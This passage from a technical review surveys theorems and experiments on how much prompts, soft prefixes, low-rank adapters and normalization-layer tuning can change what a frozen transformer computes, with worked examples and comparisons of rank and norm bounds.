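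The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes of 0s and 1s. Each instruction moves one cell left or right, writes a 0 or a 1, jumps to another instruction depending on the current cell, or halts. The machine stores each input bit in two cells, as 10 for 0 and 11 for 1, to distinguish a 0 from a blank. A program that flips one bit needs six instructions: (0) move right, (1) if the cell holds 0, go to 4, (2) write 0, (3) halt, (4) write 1, (5) halt. The transformer runs the program one step at a time and records each step in its output, from which it can reconstruct the machine's state.

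Those written steps, called a chain of thought, are essential because a transformer that has to answer immediately cannot even compute whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. Qiu and colleagues also assume exact arithmetic and replace softmax with "hardmax" attention, which gives all the weight to the highest-scoring token. Under these assumptions, the frozen weights act as a general-purpose processor. Given enough memory and time, they limit which functions a prompt can make the network compute no more than a laptop's circuits limit which programs it can run.

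### What "there exists a transformer" leaves open

Each of these theorems establishes that there is a single transformer that can compute or approximate every function in the class, given a suitable prompt for each function. An evaluator with a particular pretrained core needs to know whether that core has this property, because some transformers do not. For example, if every value matrix is zero, attention carries nothing from the prompt to the user's tokens, so the content of the prompt makes no difference.

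Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2025), in *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers*, object that the universality proofs use synthetic weights unlike those of any model in use. They also calculated the prompt size required by one of these proofs, which Hu, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave for a transformer with one layer and one head in *Fundamental Limits of Prompt Tuning Transformers*. Under that proof's bound, memorizing two input-output pairs, each two tokens long, at the embedding width of BERT-base, an early language model, requires a prompt size above 10 to the power 10⁶⁴⁰, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

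The existence theorems refute the general claim that freezing a transformer's weights always limits what a prompt can make it compute. Establishing such a limit requires an added condition on the weights, the prompt or the architecture. The constructions don't show whether ordinary training produces weights that prompts can program this freely.

### Kernel regression in an untrained attention layer

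Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, draw the weights at random and never train them, instead of designing them. Their network has one softmax attention layer with one head. The input is a single vector *x* with *d* entries, padded with a 1 and then zeros to the hidden width. A soft prompt of *n* vectors precedes *x*. The output is one number, the last coordinate of the attention result at the position of *x*.

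Their proof makes this network imitate the Nadaraya–Watson kernel estimator, a standard statistical method for predicting a function from examples. Given known points *xᵢ* with values *yᵢ*, the estimator averages the values and gives nearby points more weight:

f̂(x) = Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²) yᵢ / Σᵢ exp(−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h²)

The bandwidth *h* determines how quickly the weight falls with distance. Suppose the known points are 0, 0.5 and 1, with values 2, 4 and 0, and *h* is 0.25. For *x* = 0.4, the three points get 22%, 73% and 4% of the weight, and the estimate is 3.38.

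An attention output is also an average of values weighted by exponentials. So if prompt vector *i* had the value *yᵢ* and an attention logit (the score before softmax) equal to the kernel's exponent, the layer would compute the estimator. Multiplying out the exponent gives

−|x − xᵢ|² / 2h² = −|x|² / 2h² + x·xᵢ / h² − |xᵢ|² / 2h²

The first term is the same for every *i*, so it cancels between numerator and denominator. The remainder is linear in *x* plus a constant, and so is the attention logit between *x* and a prompt vector, because the network appended a 1 to *x*. Let *W* be the frozen query and key matrices combined into one, including the usual scaling, and let *w* be the column of the value matrix that feeds the output. Prompt vector *pᵢ* then has to satisfy

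- W₁…d pᵢ = xᵢ / h² (the first *d* rows of *W*, giving *d* equations)
- W_{d+1} pᵢ = −|xᵢ|² / 2h² + β (one equation)
- w·pᵢ = yᵢ (one equation)

In the example, the prompt vector for the middle point must produce 8, −2 + β and 4. These conditions are linear equations, which can be solved without gradient descent.

The input *x* also attends to itself, which adds a term that the kernel estimator lacks. Adding the constant *β* to the logit of every prompt vector multiplies the prompt's weight by *e^β*, so this term becomes negligible when *β* is large.

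Each prompt vector must satisfy *d* + 2 equations, with as many unknowns as the hidden width. A solution exists for every choice of points and values if the *d* + 2 rows on the left are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a combination of the others. This rank condition holds with probability 1 for independent Gaussian weights, because the rows from *W* span a subspace smaller than the whole space and the independently drawn *w* has zero probability of lying in it. Hsu and Lai extend the result to networks whose embedding and output maps are also random.

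The order of choices is now much closer to what an evaluator faces. Chance picks the network, someone picks a function, and a prompt for that function exists. The function must be Hölder continuous, meaning that |f(x) − f(x′)| is at most a constant times |x − x′|^α for some *α* between 0 and 1. When the examples are random and their values noisy, the expected squared error falls as

n^(−2α / (2α + D))

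apart from logarithmic factors, where *D* is the number of dimensions in which the inputs actually vary. No method can do better than this rate in the worst case, again up to logarithms. It is slow in high dimensions. With α = 1 and inputs on a two-dimensional surface, reducing the squared error tenfold takes about 100 times as many prompt vectors. In ten dimensions it takes about a million times as many.

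The vectors also get longer, because a more accurate estimate needs a smaller bandwidth. In the example, halving *h* raises the first target from 8 to 32. The bound on each vector's norm grows as n^(2 / (2α + D)), which is the square root of *n* on a two-dimensional surface. A wider network spreads the same targets over more coordinates, which shortens the vectors up to a point. In fully random networks, another term grows with the square root of the width, so very wide networks need longer vectors.

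Hsu and Lai tested the construction on noisy values of a smooth function on a sphere, using a hidden width of 256. The prompted random network was almost indistinguishable from the kernel estimator. When they instead trained all the attention weights and used no prompt, the error stayed high however many examples they used, because a single head with a single input vector can compute only an affine function (a linear function plus a constant). So in this network, adding a prompt to frozen random weights makes it possible to approximate functions that training all the attention weights without a prompt cannot.

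Training can fail to find a good prompt even when one exists. In the fully random version, gradient descent on the prompt learned nothing useful, although solving the equations gave a good prompt for the same weights. Hsu and Lai attribute this to attention logits too large for gradient methods. Training does work in some random networks. It worked in the coin-flip experiments, and Wang and Lin (2025), in *Prompt Tuning Transformers for Data Memorization*, found that trained prompts let randomly initialized transformers memorize finite datasets.

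A language model differs from Hsu and Lai's network in almost every other respect. It has many layers, many heads, MLPs, normalization, a causal mask that hides later tokens, and direct paths around each block. It takes a whole text as input and outputs a distribution over tokens. Hsu and Lai say it is not obvious that adding these components to a random network would only increase what prompts can do. Normalization is a particular obstacle for this construction because many language models rescale each vector before attention. Multiplying a soft-prompt vector by ten would then leave its first-layer logit unchanged, so *β* could not grow as the proof requires. A prefix whose keys and values are trained directly would avoid that rescaling.

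The theorem also assumes that the input varies in at least two fewer dimensions than the hidden width. In the experiments, the input used three of 256 coordinates. The theorem is a strong result about attention, but it doesn't establish that a prompt can make a deployed model compute any function of a text.

### Two inputs with the same last token

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also proved a negative result for one layer. They constructed two inputs that end in the same token but begin with different ones, and chose a different answer for each. No prompt of any length makes the layer give the chosen answer to both inputs.

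The reason is that a prompt pulls attention outputs toward a point, as described above for a prefix. That point depends on the prompt and the query, and the query at the last position is *x₀* in both inputs, so the prompt can pull the two old attention outputs, *t₁* and *t₂*, only toward one shared point, though by different amounts. They can reach the targets *t₁′* and *t₂′* only if the line from *t₁* through *t₁′* meets the line from *t₂* through *t₂′*. Two lines almost never meet in a space of hundreds of dimensions, though they usually do in a plane. The MLP cannot correct this if it is invertible or nearly so, as Wang and colleagues assume.

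Experiments on small networks with vectors of ten entries confirmed this. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding vectors to the prompt stopped reducing the error. A rank-2 LoRA on the MLP fitted both examples with an error below 10⁻¹⁰.

Hsu and Lai's theorem doesn't conflict with this, because the input vector in their network is the query. Different inputs therefore divide their attention among the prompt vectors differently. In Wang and colleagues' examples, the inputs differ only in an earlier token, which doesn't affect the last token's query. This is realistic for the first layer of a language model, since many questions end in the same question mark. In later layers, the vector at that position already contains information from the rest of the text, so the argument no longer applies. Wang and colleagues leave the extension to several layers open.

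Meyer and colleagues showed that the one-layer limit extends to a layer with *h* heads if its width exceeds *h*² + 2*h*. A layer the size of BERT-base's has 12 heads and a width of 768, well above the threshold of 168. The researchers also showed that the limit holds when the answers need only be approximately right.

### Counting the answers a prompt can fix

For networks of any depth, Meyer and colleagues count. Suppose the network has Lipschitz constant *L*, so that two prompts a small distance apart produce outputs at most *L* times as far apart. Prompts closer together than about *ε*/*L* then give the same answers to within *ε*. If every vector has norm at most *r* and *d* entries, a prompt of *p* vectors has at most about (3Lr/ε)^(dp) distinguishable versions. A list of answers made up of *q* output vectors has at least (r/3ε)^(dq) distinguishable versions. Once the second number is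 larger, most lists of answers are out of reach, which happens when

q > p · log(3Lr/ε) / log(r/3ε)

With *r* = 30, *ε* = 1 and *L* = 100, the ratio of logarithms is about 4, so each prompt vector can fix at most about four output vectors. Raising *L* to a million increases this only to about eight. So for a fixed network and norm bound, the number of arbitrary answers a prompt can store grows at most linearly with its length. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues have a matching result for one layer, where some sets of *n* examples need at least *n* prompt vectors. Hsu and Lai's construction is also linear, since it uses one vector per known point.

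Meyer and colleagues' second theorem caps memory for prompts of any length, provided the norms of their vectors stay bounded. Attention takes a weighted average over tokens, so the network's response to a very long prompt depends on how the prompt's vectors are distributed and hardly at all on how many there are. Because vectors of bounded norm occupy a bounded region, a finite set of distributions can approximate all the possible ones to any given precision. Beyond a certain length, a longer prompt can therefore only repeat, to that precision, effects that a shorter one could produce.

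As published, the theorem counts outputs at the prompt's own positions as well as the user's, and in a long prompt the user's positions are a tiny part of the total. Meyer and colleagues say that position information can restrict the count to the user's part. The general idea seems sound if the count is restricted this way, but the exact bound does not measure how many questions a prompted model can answer correctly.

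### Does the norm condition reconcile the two sides?

For Hsu and Lai's network, the cap on memory is compatible with universality because the cap applies only to prompt vectors whose norms stay within a fixed *r*. A network that can approximate every function must be able to store any number of arbitrary answers, and the norms of their prompt vectors grow without limit as the target accuracy rises. Their remarks also show that a longer prompt can replace part of this growth. Repeating the whole prompt many times would suppress the input's attention to itself, just as a large *β* does, but it cannot make the kernel narrower. To treat two neighboring inputs very differently, the layer needs logits that change steeply between them, and with frozen weights only prompt vectors with larger norms can supply that.

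The cap also rises very quickly with the norm. In the bound that Meyer and colleagues use for one attention layer, *L* contains the factor exp(2‖A‖r²), where *A* is the query and key matrices combined. If ‖A‖ is 1, doubling *r* from 2 to 4 raises this factor from about 3,000 to about 8 × 10¹³. The cap holds for any fixed norm, but the bound may be far too loose for an evaluator to learn anything from it about a particular model.

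The other universality theorems avoid the cap for reasons other than norms. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues use prompts with entries between 0 and 1 at every accuracy, but they build a new network for each permitted error, and that network can be as sensitive to its prompt as the accuracy requires. Qiu and colleagues use a single network and a finite vocabulary, but the counting argument does not apply because hardmax attention jumps from one token to another when their scores cross, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant.

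| Result | Network fixed first | What grows for harder targets |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Built for one error level and one *L* | The network itself |
| Petrov and colleagues | A constructed attention head, or a stack of layers | Prefix length, and depth for longer sequences |
| Nakada and colleagues | A constructed transformer | Prompt length or numerical precision |
| Qiu and colleagues | One constructed transformer with hardmax attention | Prompt length, written steps and precision |
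| Hsu and Lai | Almost any random one-layer softmax network | Prompt length and norm |

Weak evidence suggests that norms matter in trained models. When Wang, Chauhan and colleagues tuned soft prompts for LLaMA 7B, the prompt's norm kept rising until the training loss leveled off, which they interpreted as the prompt overcoming a limit on its capacity. But LLaMA normalizes vectors before attention, and gradient descent tends to lengthen any vector whose length has little effect on the output, so the norm could have risen even if it mattered little.

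### Prompts made of real tokens

Every vector in a text prompt comes from a fixed vocabulary, so the prompt can get longer but cannot use large norms. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* shows that length is a poor substitute. When a prompt is much longer than the answer, the loss of distinction described above affects any two questions with the same length and last token. When a prompt is much shorter than a long answer, it barely changes the average loss per token, because its influence fades as the answer goes on. Prompts whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

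Qiu and colleagues' programs are also made of real tokens, but they work at any length. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* attributes the difference to Qiu and colleagues' specially constructed transformer. Hardmax attention is probably an important part of the reason, because it gives all the weight to a single top-scoring token, no matter how many other tokens surround it.

Deciding whether any text prompt of polynomial length brings a transformer's loss below a given level is NP-complete, even for one question and one answer. Unless P equals NP, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time. This is a worst-case result, and search methods often find good prompts in practice. But an evaluator who fails to find a prompt that elicits a harmful behavior has not shown that none exists.

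The same work bounds how many examples are needed for a prompt's success rate on them to be close to its success rate on new ones. For a prompt of 100 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000, about 3.6 million examples guarantee, with 95% confidence, that the two rates are within five percentage points of each other. This figure covers every possible prompt of that length, including one chosen because it did well on those same examples. For a prompt fixed before the test, a standard bound requires fewer than a thousand examples.

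### How much of the behavior a prompt replaces

In the settings of the universality theorems, freezing the weights rules out no function in the class. Some functions become unreachable when the prompt's length, norm or precision is limited, or when the architecture prevents the prompt from producing them, as a single layer does for inputs that share their last token. But low expressivity does not limit how many inputs get a different output, as the one-number update showed.

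In Hsu and Lai's construction, for example, the smallest possible update is a single prompt vector (*n* = 1). The estimator then averages only one value, so for large *β* the network returns the constant *y₁* for every input.

Suppose someone wants to change the output near one point and keep the unprompted network's answers elsewhere. Because the large *β* makes the input's own contribution negligible, the prompt must also supply the old answers from known points spread over the whole input space, and it reproduces them only approximately. In this construction, a local change therefore takes a long prompt, though a single vector is enough to overwrite the output everywhere.

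## How far low-rank adapters can move a frozen network

A low-rank adapter (LoRA) adds to the frozen weight matrices, so the limits on prompts and prefixes don't apply to it. In the equal-size comparison above, an adapter learned a counting task that a prefix could not. An adapter is limited by its rank. In a single layer, low rank restricts how the output can change but hardly restricts which inputs it changes for. Across layers the ranks add up, and theorems show that with enough total rank an adapter can turn some frozen networks into any other network of a certain size. Ordinary adapters are far smaller than the theorems require for a target network as large as the frozen one. How much they can change the network's behavior depends on the pretrained weights and the task.

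### Few directions of change, almost every input

For an input *x*, a rank-1 update *uv*ᵀ adds (*v*·*x*)*u* to the output of the frozen matrix *W*. If *u* = (2, 0, −1) and *v* = (1, 1, 0), then for the input (3, −1, 4), *v*·*x* is 2 and the output moves by (4, 0, −2). For (1, −1, 7), *v*·*x* is 0 and the output stays the same. The update can only move the output along *u*, so it never changes the second entry, or the sum of the first entry and twice the third.

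A rank-*r* update to a layer with *m* outputs preserves *m* − *r* independent linear combinations of those outputs on every input. It leaves the whole output unchanged only for inputs perpendicular to all *r* of its input directions, which are even rarer in practice than inputs perpendicular to a single direction.

The size of the change varies between inputs. In 4,096 dimensions, a random direction typically overlaps with *v* about 1/64 as much as a direction parallel to *v* does, so a rank-1 adapter whose *v* matches a feature that is rare in ordinary text may barely affect most inputs. But if nearly all activations share a component along *v*, a rank-1 adapter shifts nearly all of them by a similar amount.

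The preserved combinations are most useful in the last layer. A rank-1 update *uv*ᵀ to the output matrix changes the logit of token *t* by *u_t*(*v*·*h*), where *h* is the final activation. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities stays the same if their entries in *u* are equal. But training determines *u*, so an evaluator can identify these ratios only afterwards. When the update is in an earlier layer, the nonlinear functions that follow mix changed and unchanged combinations, so nothing about the model's outputs need stay the same.

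Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Correspondence and Universal Approximation in Diagonal plus Low-Rank Neural Networks*, study layers without a frozen matrix. A layer that consists only of a low-rank matrix ignores every difference between inputs that is perpendicular to its few input directions. They call this "orthogonal blindness" and show that adding a multiple of the identity matrix, which takes one extra parameter, removes it. In LoRA, the update ignores most input directions, but the frozen *W* carries that information through the adapted layer.

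### Ranks add up across layers

Zeng and Lee (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Low-Rank Adaptation*, start with a network that has no nonlinear functions, so its *L* layers simply multiply the input by *W₁*, then *W₂*, up to *W_L*. The target is a single matrix *W̄*. The gap between target and frozen network is

E = W̄ − W_L···W₁

Any matrix is a sum of rank-1 pieces with mutually perpendicular directions, and its singular values σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … are the strengths of those pieces. The best rank-*r* approximation keeps the *r* strongest pieces, so its largest error on an input of length 1 is σ_(r+1), the strength of the strongest piece left out.

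With an adapter of rank at most *R* on every layer, Zeng and Lee prove that the smallest achievable error is

min ‖(W_L + ΔW_L)···(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W̄‖ = σ_(RL+1)(E)

Together, the *L* adapters can get exactly as close to the target as one adapter of rank *RL* applied to the whole product. The theorem requires the frozen matrices to be invertible, and their product to stay invertible when certain sums of the largest singular components of *E* are added to it. Random weights drawn from a continuous distribution meet these conditions with probability 1.

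The proof has two halves. With two layers, the adapters change the product by

(W₂ + ΔW₂)(W₁ + ΔW₁) − W₂W₁ = W₂ΔW₁ + ΔW₂(W₁ + ΔW₁)

Each term on the right contains one adapter as a factor, so its rank is at most *R*, and the sum has rank at most 2*R*. The same expansion for *L* layers gives *L* terms and a total rank of at most *RL*. So no choice of adapters can approximate *E* more closely than the best rank-*RL* approximation does.

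The other half shows that some choice does equally well. Divide the *RL* strongest pieces of *E* into *L* groups of *R*, and assign one group *E_l* to each layer. Then solve for the adapters one at a time, starting from the first layer, by undoing the multiplications on either side:

ΔW_l = (W_L···W_(l+1))⁻¹ E_l ((W_(l−1) + ΔW_(l−1))···(W₁ + ΔW₁))⁻¹

Multiplying by invertible matrices doesn't change rank, so each adapter has rank at most *R*. The invertibility conditions ensure that every inverse used in the construction exists.

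As a worked case, let the width be 8 and let all four frozen layers be identity matrices, so the network returns its input unchanged. The target multiplies the eight entries of the input by 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2. The gap multiplies them by 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, which are also its singular values. With rank 2, the total is 2 × 4 = 8, and since σ₉ is zero, an exact match is possible:

| Layer | What its rank-2 adapter corrects | Factors on the eight entries after this layer |
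|---|---|---|
| 1 | Entries 1 and 2 | 9, 8, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 2 | Entries 3 and 4 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| 3 | Entries 5 and 6 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 1, 1 |
| 4 | Entries 7 and 8 | 9, 8, 7, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 |

With rank 1, the four adapters can correct only four entries. Correcting the first four is optimal and leaves the fifth entry with a factor of 1 instead of 5, so the error is σ₅ = 4. If the trainer keeps only the first layer's adapter and cuts it to rank 1, the network multiplies the first entry by 9 and leaves the rest unchanged. Even this single rank-1 adapter changes the output for every input whose first entry is not zero.

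Chen and colleagues reach a similar count without a pretrained core. They build a matrix *W* as a product of layers, each a multiple of the identity plus a rank-*r* matrix. This takes exactly κ/*r* layers, rounded up, where κ is the smallest rank that remains after subtracting a nonzero multiple of the identity from *W*. For the target above, subtracting 9 times the identity removes one entry and leaves rank 7, so with *r* = 2 the product again needs four layers.

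### ReLU networks and the retrained biases

A ReLU network adds a bias vector after each multiplication and then replaces every negative entry with zero. Zeng and Lee compare a frozen network of width *D* and depth *L* with a target of the same width and a smaller or equal depth *L̄*. They assign an equal block of *M* = *L*/*L̄* frozen layers to each target layer. For random weights in both networks, adapters can then match the target exactly, with probability 1, if

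R ≥ D / M = width × target depth / frozen depth

A frozen network with 32 layers and width 4,096 would need adapters of rank 512 to match a random target with four layers. A smaller adapter is enough if the difference between a block's product and its target layer has low rank.

The proof also depends on retraining the biases. Suppose that, for every permitted input, the entries of a layer's product lie between −3 and 3. A bias of 3 makes them all nonnegative, so the ReLU passes them on unchanged, and a later bias subtracts the shift. Zeng and Lee use this to make every layer in a block linear except the last, then apply the linear theorem. This method works only for inputs of bounded size, because a fixed bias cannot keep a ReLU active for arbitrarily large negative values. In a small experiment, LoRA with retrained biases did somewhat better than LoRA with fixed biases when few parameters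 were trained, and the difference shrank as the adapters grew.

Where an update is applied can matter more than how many weights it trains. Zeng and Lee also prove that if the first layer of a random ReLU network stays frozen, training all the later layers cannot make the network exactly match a random one-layer target. The frozen ReLUs send many different inputs to zero, and later layers cannot recover the difference. Those later layers have (*L* − 1)*D*² weights, while adapters spread over all layers need only about 2*D*² to match the target.

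### Why transformers need half the embedding size

Zeng and Lee consider a frozen transformer and a target transformer with the same depth and embedding size *D*. If the weights are random, adapters of rank *D*/2 (rounded up) can make the frozen model match the target exactly on every input. The trainer adapts every head's attention matrices, the second MLP matrix of the last block, and the output matrix, and retrains the biases.

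The one-half figure comes from the two-layer case of the linear theorem. A head's attention scores depend on its query and key matrices only through their product, and its output depends on the value matrix and output projection only through theirs. Two adapters of rank *D*/2, one on each matrix in a pair, can therefore together make up a difference of full rank *D*.

Most of the MLP matrices stay frozen, although the target's are different. The attention adapters compensate for this. In the first block, for example, they set the product of the value and output matrices to

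W₁⁻¹ W̄₁ W̄_O W̄_V

where *W₁* is the frozen first MLP matrix and the bars mark the target's matrices. When the model then multiplies by *W₁*, the inverse cancels it, and the result is what the target's own MLP matrix would have produced.

Zeng and Lee leave out normalization and skip connections, which carry each block's input around the block. In a real transformer, part of the MLP's input bypasses the attention adapters through these connections, so this cancellation would fail. Their attention heads also use full *D* × *D* matrices, while the heads of real models are much narrower. The theorem shows what adapters can do in a simplified transformer, and its threshold may be too high or too low for an actual language model.

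### How large the adapters are at the thresholds

An adapter of rank *R* on a *D* × *D* matrix contains 2*RD* trained numbers. In the ReLU case, *L* adapters of rank *DL̄*/*L* contain 2*D*²*L̄* numbers in total, exactly twice as many as the target has weights. In the transformer case, an adapter of rank *D*/2 contains *D*² numbers, as many as the matrix it modifies. At a width of 4,096, and not counting biases, this gives:

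| Case | Rank | Trained numbers per matrix | Share of the full matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, core as deep as the target | 4,096 | 33,554,432 | 200% |
| ReLU, core 8 times as deep | 512 | 4,194,304 | 25% |
| ReLU, core 256 times as deep | 16 | 131,072 | 0.78% |
| Transformer, equal depth | 2,048 | 16,777,216 | 100% |

The adapters in the third row have an ordinary rank, under 1% of each matrix, but this requires 256 frozen layers for every layer of the target. Together, the adapters are small compared with the core but contain twice as many numbers as the target has weights.

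So a large enough adapter can reach any target in these classes even when the core is frozen. The theorems don't establish this for small adapters, and the linear theorem shows that they can't reach every target, because some error remains whenever the rank of the gap exceeds *RL*.

### Errors below the threshold

The remaining error depends on how quickly the gap's singular values fall. Suppose a linear network has 32 layers of width 4,096 and a rank-16 adapter on each, for a total rank of 512. If the gap is a random matrix with independent entries, σ₅₁₃ is about 77% of σ₁, so the best adapters reduce the largest error by only 23%. If the singular values instead fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, the best adapters reduce it by 99.8%. A good pretrained core helps if it makes the gap's singular values fall quickly, as in the second case.

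For ReLU networks, Zeng and Lee bound the average error. Let *E_i* be the singular value σ_(RM+1) of the gap at target layer *i*. Some set of rank-*R* adapters has an average error of at most

β · Σᵢ maxₖ(‖W̄ₖ‖ + Eₖ)^(L̄−i) · Eᵢ

where *β* depends on the size of the inputs and the target's parameters, and ‖W̄ₖ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared weights. *Rank-Accuracy Trade-off for LoRA* (2026) describes this bound as independent of rank, but the rank enters through the index of the singular value. The bound has a different weakness, which is that the first layer's error gets multiplied once for each later layer. For a ten-layer target whose matrices have a norm of 64, typical for random weights at width 4,096, that factor is at least 64⁹, or about 2 × 10¹⁶. So the formula shows which quantities matter but gives no useful estimate for a deep network.

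Zeng and Lee tested their constructions on networks of width 16, with twice as many frozen layers as target layers. The error came close to zero at rank 8, as predicted. At low ranks, adapters trained by gradient descent did better than the constructed ones on a two-layer ReLU target, probably because the construction forces the adapted network to reproduce the target's intermediate results as well as its output. At high ranks, gradient descent stopped at a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴ while the construction reached about 10⁻⁸, so training can fail to find an accurate adapter even when one exists. On small transformers, gradient descent again did better at low ranks but improved little as the rank rose.

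### What the training examples reveal about an update

Recent theory considers only the part of the gap between two weight matrices that changes a layer's outputs on the training data. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation Landscape* (Nguyen-Chi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studies an update *T* to one layer of an otherwise frozen network. The training loss depends on *T* only through the product *TH*, where the columns of *H* are the activations that enter the layer during training. Two updates with the same *TH* produce identical predictions on every training example.

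An adapter therefore never needs a high rank to fit a small training set. If 100 activation vectors enter the layer during training, an adapter of rank at most 100 can reproduce the effect of any full-rank update on those vectors. This adapter is the full update restricted to the subspace that the 100 vectors span.

For the same reason, the training examples do little to determine the adapter's effect on other inputs. Suppose a layer has two inputs and one output, and the only training activation is (1, 0). The updates (2, 0) and (2, 5) both add 2 to the output on that activation. On the activation (1, 1) they add 2 and 7, and on (0, 1) they add 0 and 5. Both updates have rank 1, so neither the rank nor a perfect fit to the training data determines how the adapter behaves on other inputs. A penalty on the size of the update would favor (2, 0), and Nguyen-Chi and colleagues assume such a penalty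 in their theorems.

They tested their estimate of the required rank on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, adapting one query block in a single head in each of two layers. Adapters at or above the estimated rank ended with nearly the same training loss as full fine-tuning, and those below it did worse. But with many training examples, the estimate rose to 128, the full width of the head, which means only that an adapter with no restriction on its rank is sufficient.

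Conangla Planes (2026), in *How Much Rank Does LoRA Need?*, asks how closely a query adapter of rank *r* can reproduce a known target's attention on inputs from a given task. The answer depends on the target update *Δ* after weighting it by the keys and queries that the task produces:

D = G^(1/2) Δ Σ^(1/2), T_r = sum of the squared singular values of D after the first r

Here *G* summarizes which changes affect the attention scores, given the keys, and *Σ* summarizes which query activations occur. Suppose *Δ* has a strong piece that no task input activates and a weak piece that matters on nearly every task input. A rank-1 adapter that copies the strong piece has no effect on the task, while one that copies the weak piece matches the target's attention exactly on the task. On inputs outside the task, omitting the strong piece may make a large difference.

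Under assumptions about how keys and queries vary, some rank-*r* adapter brings the average KL divergence from the target's attention to at most the smaller of *T_r*/4 and √(2*T_r*). If *T_r* is 0.04, for example, this upper bound is 0.01 nats. The lower bound has the same form but a much smaller constant, and with plausible values for the assumptions, the two bounds can differ by a factor of 20,000. Both apply to the attention of a single head, and Conangla Planes gives no bound on the model's outputs.

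The softmax can lower the required rank further, because very different scores produce nearly the same attention once one token dominates. Conangla Planes constructs examples where matching the finite scores takes rank 9, but rank 6 is enough to get arbitrarily close to the limit that the attention pattern approaches as those scores grow.

### Small adapters on pretrained models

The frozen core's weights make a large difference at low rank. Zeng and Lee trained adapters on RoBERTa-base, a language model with 110 million parameters, once with its pretrained weights and once with random ones. The task was to judge whether one sentence follows from another, with three possible answers. At rank 2, accuracy was 86.1% with the pretrained core and 52.3% with the random one. Raising the rank to 6 brought the random core to only 54.4%. The theorem's threshold for RoBERTa-base, whose width is 768,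 would be rank 384. A random core is no obstacle at that rank, but it limited accuracy at these much lower ranks.

Even a rank-1 adapter can be enough from a good starting point. *Writing Weights or Training Them?* (2026) reports one with 676,416 trained parameters, 0.09% of the model. With it, the model correctly answered all 128 questions in one test of spatial reasoning and 196 to 199 of 200 in another. The model already contained some hand-computed weight edits for these tasks, so the result doesn't show what a rank-1 adapter could add to an unedited core.

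Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence of the limits of low-rank adapters in *Procedural Knowledge Is Not Low-Rank*. They trained models to lead customers through procedures with many branches, such as booking a trip or making an insurance claim, and another language model graded the conversations from 1 to 5. On the 55-step insurance procedure, a fully fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model scored 4.47 for completing the task correctly, compared with 2.10 for a rank-128 adapter. On a simpler technical support procedure, the scores were 4.50 and 4.14.

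Dennis and colleagues attribute the difference to the shape of the update from full fine-tuning. Its effective rank, a measure of how many directions the update is spread across, averaged between 761 and 1,026, and the 128 strongest components of each matrix held only 43% to 51% of the squared norm. They conclude that no rank-128 adapter could express more than about half of what full fine-tuning learned.

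That conclusion is too strong, because squared norm measures how much of a matrix an approximation captures, not how much of the matrix's effect on the outputs it preserves. *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale* (2026) reports results for matrices trained to read predictions from a model's intermediate activations. Cutting a full-rank matrix down to rank 64 kept 59% of the squared norm of its learned part and raised the KL divergence by 54%. Training a matrix at rank 64 from the start produced a different solution that performed within 7% of the full-rank one.

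Another result from Dennis and colleagues suggests that limited expressivity is not the problem. On the travel procedure, the score fell from 2.54 at rank 32 to 2.10 at rank 128. A rank-128 adapter can represent everything a rank-32 adapter can, so the decline must come from training. The researchers used one learning rate for all their adapters. They argue that a different rate would not have helped because the loss on held-out text had already reached its minimum, but the rank-32 adapter behaved worse than full fine-tuning despite its lower loss. Their experiments are good evidence that this way of training adapters fails on long procedures, but weak evidence that no small adapter could succeed.

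How much of an update a model needs also depends on the training method. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, trained all the weights of models with 7 to 32 billion parameters by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They then kept only the strongest rank-1 piece of the change to each matrix and scaled it up to the size of the whole change. These models averaged about 99% of the fully trained models' accuracy on reasoning tests. The same reduction did not preserve the accuracy gained from supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers. Each matrix keeps its own rank-1 piece, so the model still receives hundreds of rank-1 changes. Similar accuracy also doesn't mean that the reduced model gives the same answers as the fully trained one.

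Even where a good rank-1 adapter exists, ordinary training may miss it. LoRA normally starts from random input directions, and a rank-1 adapter has only one. *When Is Rank-1 Enough?* (2026) points out that in about 1,000 dimensions this direction is almost perpendicular to any particular useful one, which reduces the useful part of the gradient to roughly 3% of its full size. Training can then become unstable or collapse, whereas adapters of rank 8 and above have several directions to use. An evaluator who trains a rank-1 adapter and fails to elicit a hidden skill may have started in a bad direction.

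## Training only biases, normalization layers or a dozen numbers

A rank-1 adapter on one 4,096 × 4,096 matrix trains 8,192 numbers, but an update can train far fewer. A trainer can adjust only the biases or the scaling factors in the normalization layers, or train a dozen numbers that control changes to hundreds of matrices. In theory, adjusting only the scaling factors and biases can make a large enough random network compute almost any function. Researchers have reported large gains in mathematics from training as few as 13 numbers.

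### Scales and shifts on a random network

A normalization layer ends by scaling and shifting each neuron's input. If *W* is the frozen weight matrix, the layer computes

σ(ΓWx + β)

where σ is the ReLU, Γ is a diagonal matrix of trained scales and β is a vector of trained shifts. This looks like a weak kind of update, because neither Γ nor β can combine the entries of *x* in a new way. Giannou, Rajput and Papailiopoulos (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Tuning Only the Normalization Layers*, prove that it is powerful when the network is wide enough. Their target can be any ReLU network of width *d* whose weight matrices have norm at most 1. They take a random network with twice as many layers, alternating between widths *d*² and *d*. With probability 1, some choice of scales and shifts makes it match the target exactly on every input of length at most 1.

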